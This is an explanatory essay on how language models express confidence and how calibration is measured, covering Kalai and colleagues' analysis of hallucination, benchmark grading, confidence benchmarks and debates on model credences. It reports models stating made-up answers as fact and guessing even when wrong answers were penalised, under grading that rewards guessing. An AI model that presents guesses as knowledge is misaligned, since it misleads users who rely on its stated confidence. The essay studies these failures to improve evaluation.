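As in the example of the forged pages, the gap between 0.875 and 1 reflects the model's limited ability to recognise what it knows. If training improved that ability, the best report for the 60 known answers would rise towards 1, even though the model would have learned nothing new about the questions' subject.

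Training may be able to close part of the gap. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state calibrated confidence. Afterwards, most of its errors came with low confidence, and confident errors fell more than tenfold without a loss of reasoning accuracy. The paper suggests that the signal separating right answers from wrong ones was already present in the pretrained model, and that training made the stated confidence follow it more closely. If so, the training mostly taught the model to report which of its answers were reliable, and added little to its knowledge of the world.

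### Three standards for a score

A researcher can score confidence against the truth, against the probability that the text in the context supports, or against what the model knows. In the bridge example, the model's other knowledge favours 2019 by 4 to 1, and after reading the false page it states 83% confidence in 2021. The page alone would support 95% if the two years were equally plausible to begin with.

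| Standard | Right confidence in 2021 | Squared distance from 83% |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0% | 0.69 |
| The probability the page supports | 95% | 0.01 |
| What the model knows, if it doesn't know the date | 83% | 0 |
| What the model knows, if it knows the date and the page doesn't defeat that knowledge | 0% | 0.69 |

Scoring against the truth has the great advantage that researchers usually know the right answers and needn't agree about anything else. It also suits users, who want to know when the bridge reopened. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a thinker gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she really assigns. Over many questions like those a model will get in use, scoring against the truth will therefore tend to favour models that respond well to their evidence. It is a poor guide to whether a model has done so on a single question, or on a set of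 questions chosen to mislead.

Scoring against the context makes sense for a tool that summarises documents, since its users want to know what the documents support. But this standard penalises a model for using anything it retained from training, and it requires someone to estimate how reliable the documents are.

Judging a model's confidence against what it knows fits E=K best but is the hardest standard to apply. A researcher would have to find out which truths the model has retained, whether it got them from a good source, and what it took in from the page, and then choose initial probabilities. An easier approximation is to report calibration separately according to whether the model reliably answers the question without a page and whether the page is true. High confidence in a false page would then count most heavily against a model on questions it had reliably answered without one.

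### Why a calibrated model makes errors

The word "calibration" also describes an effect of pretraining on a model, which Kalai and colleagues use to explain why models make things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

False statements in the training text can cause such errors, but Kalai and colleagues show that errors would occur even if the text contained none. Their proof turns a language model into a test of whether an answer is valid. Take all the possible answers to a question, and count how many are wrong. If the model gives an answer a probability greater than one divided by that number, the test classes the answer as valid, and otherwise as an error. Now run the test on a mixture, half of it valid answers from the training text and half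 of it wrong answers chosen at random. The model's own rate of errors when it generates answers obeys the inequality

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

Here δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the difference between the share of answers above the cutoff in the training text and the share above the cutoff in the model's output.

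Suppose, for example, that a model has learned that people answer questions about birthdays with a date, but it has no information about a particular person's birthday, so it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date falls just below the cutoff, so the test classes them all as errors. This is wrong for the correct dates, which make up half of the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. There are two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know". Nothing is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

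A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But if the training text always answered such questions with a date, all of the model's output would be above the cutoff and none of the training text would be. So δ would be 1, its largest possible value, and the inequality would no longer require any errors. Pretraining pushes models away from this solution, because if δ were not 0, multiplying all the probabilities above the cutoff by some factor, and adjusting the rest to fit, would reduce the training penalty. Pretraining would therefore tend to make this change in any model flexible enough to allow it.

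Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern. The estimate, an earlier version of which appeared in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because training text mentions them repeatedly. Errors on facts like birthdays are not inevitable after posttraining. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program with a database and a calculator could avoid them by answering "I don't know" to everything else.

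Under E=K, the pretrained model's probabilities are reasonable. If it knows nothing relevant about a person's birthday, its evidence supports a probability of about 1/365 for each date. Its mistake is picking one of those dates at random and stating it as a fact. Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that one should assert only what one knows, and by that rule the model should have said that it didn't know.

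This also explains a surprising remark in the version of the work published in *Nature*. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that finished models shouldn't hallucinate and "hence should be poorly calibrated". They mean that such a model should say "I don't know" in places where its training text would give a date, so its output no longer matches the text. Its confidence can still match how often its answers are right.

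### Grading that rewards guessing

Posttraining should teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with an expected score of 1/365, is better than admitting ignorance. In their 2025 paper, they found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

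One proposal is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than 0.75.

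In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and, if the answers disagree, says it doesn't know. Under ordinary grading, where the model isn't told the rules, this method lowered every model's score. GPT-5 went from 49% right to 42%, and Grok 4 from 49% to 36%. With a one-point deduction for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.28. When the researchers stated the rules in the question, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

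Without the method, all four models scored below zero when the question said that a wrong answer would lose 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Even after this warning, they gave many answers that they didn't know to be true. Having a model answer twice is a crude way to identify these answers, because it catches guesses that vary but misses falsehoods that the model repeats consistently.

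### How well calibrated recent models are

Results for recent models depend on the measure of confidence. Most published comparisons of commercial models use stated percentages, since developers often don't release token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each model three times per question for an answer and a percentage for its confidence. Some questions needed calculation or reasoning about physical objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of the seventh chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. A quarter were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

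The right-hand column below shows the squared error each would have had by stating its overall share of right answers every time:

| | Share right | Calibration error | Average squared error | Squared error with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
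| A human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models did much better than they would have by giving the same confidence every time, so their percentages help separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done better by saying 55% every time. Five of the 15 models did worse than someone who guessed at random and always said 25%, which gives a score of 0.1875. The comparison with people is weak because there was only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The differences among the top scores are also smaller than the variation between runs.

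On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to give their answers a probability of 25%, which is what someone with no information should give each of four options. But they were right far more than a quarter of the time, so they were underconfident by the standard of calibration. Perhaps they knew something relevant, such as which colours are common for kiosks. Or the right options may have been easier to guess than the question writer intended. The test can't distinguish these explanations. Under E=K, 25% was too low for the models' evidence if the first is correct, but matched it if the second is.

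*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states before reasoning from the confidence it states afterwards, because the later figure can take the reasoning into account. If reasoning gives the model new knowledge, the two figures should be judged against different evidence, and both could be right even if they differ.

A model's stated confidence can differ from measures taken inside the network. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it examined contained well-calibrated information about whether their answers were right. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Information about accuracy lay along one direction in that space, and stated confidence lay along another, almost at right angles to it. When the researchers read the first signal and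 adjusted the network so that its stated confidence matched, calibration improved substantially. So a model that states poorly calibrated percentages may still contain better information about its own accuracy.

### Whether the numbers are credences

All of these results describe a number that a researcher has taken from a model. Keeling and Street doubt that any such number reliably gives the model's credence. They first argue that researchers mean to measure credences, understood as real states that help to explain what a model does. Researchers say they want honest models, and they worry that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, whereas an engineer who wanted only useful percentages wouldn't care where they came from.

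The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in a claim is to ask it. But its reply is sampled at random from several possible replies, so a reply of 75% might as easily have been 85%. Keeling and Street allow that asking 100 times could help, if most of the replies fell close together.

A problem specific to repeated sampling is that the spread of answers depends partly on settings the user chooses. One of these is temperature, and lowering it makes the more probable tokens more dominant. Suppose a model splits its probability 70% to 30% between the tokens for two answers at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it would give the more probable answer about 84% of the time, and at 2 about 60%. The model's weights are the same throughout, so at most one of these figures can be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all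 the tokens instead of only the most likely ones. That removes the distortion, but they still see no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should equal the model's confidence in it.

Token probabilities avoid random sampling, but they belong to tokens and credences belong to propositions. Keeling and Street consider a series of ways to get from one to the other:

- The credence could be the probability of "Yes" in reply to a question. But "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes.
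- Adding up the probabilities of all such words leaves out the probability that goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no don't add up to 1.
- Dividing by the total for yes and no ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. If "Yes" has 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them.

Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, and there is no reason to prefer one wording to another.

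One response is to look inside the network. If it contains a signal that tracks accuracy better than anything in the model's output, perhaps that signal is the model's credence. Keeling and Street discussed earlier work in which probes predicted whether a statement was true. They replied that such a signal shows that the network contains information about truth, not that it has beliefs. The same signal could appear if a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. The more recent finding that stated confidence and the accuracy signal are nearly independent seems to strengthen their doubts about asking the model, whatever it shows about the signal.

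Another response is to define credences by choices, as many economists do, so that a person's credence is whatever number makes best sense of the bets she accepts. Keeling and Street set this view aside because researchers who attribute credences to models mean something else, and because a number derived from choices wouldn't explain them. But a researcher could adopt it, and tests that state a penalty for wrong answers already offer such bets. If a model answers a question when a wrong answer loses 3 points and declines when it loses 9, it is acting as if its confidence were between 75% and 90%. A researcher could compare that range with the model's evidence, provided that the model makes the same choices when the question is reworded. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not nearly enough.
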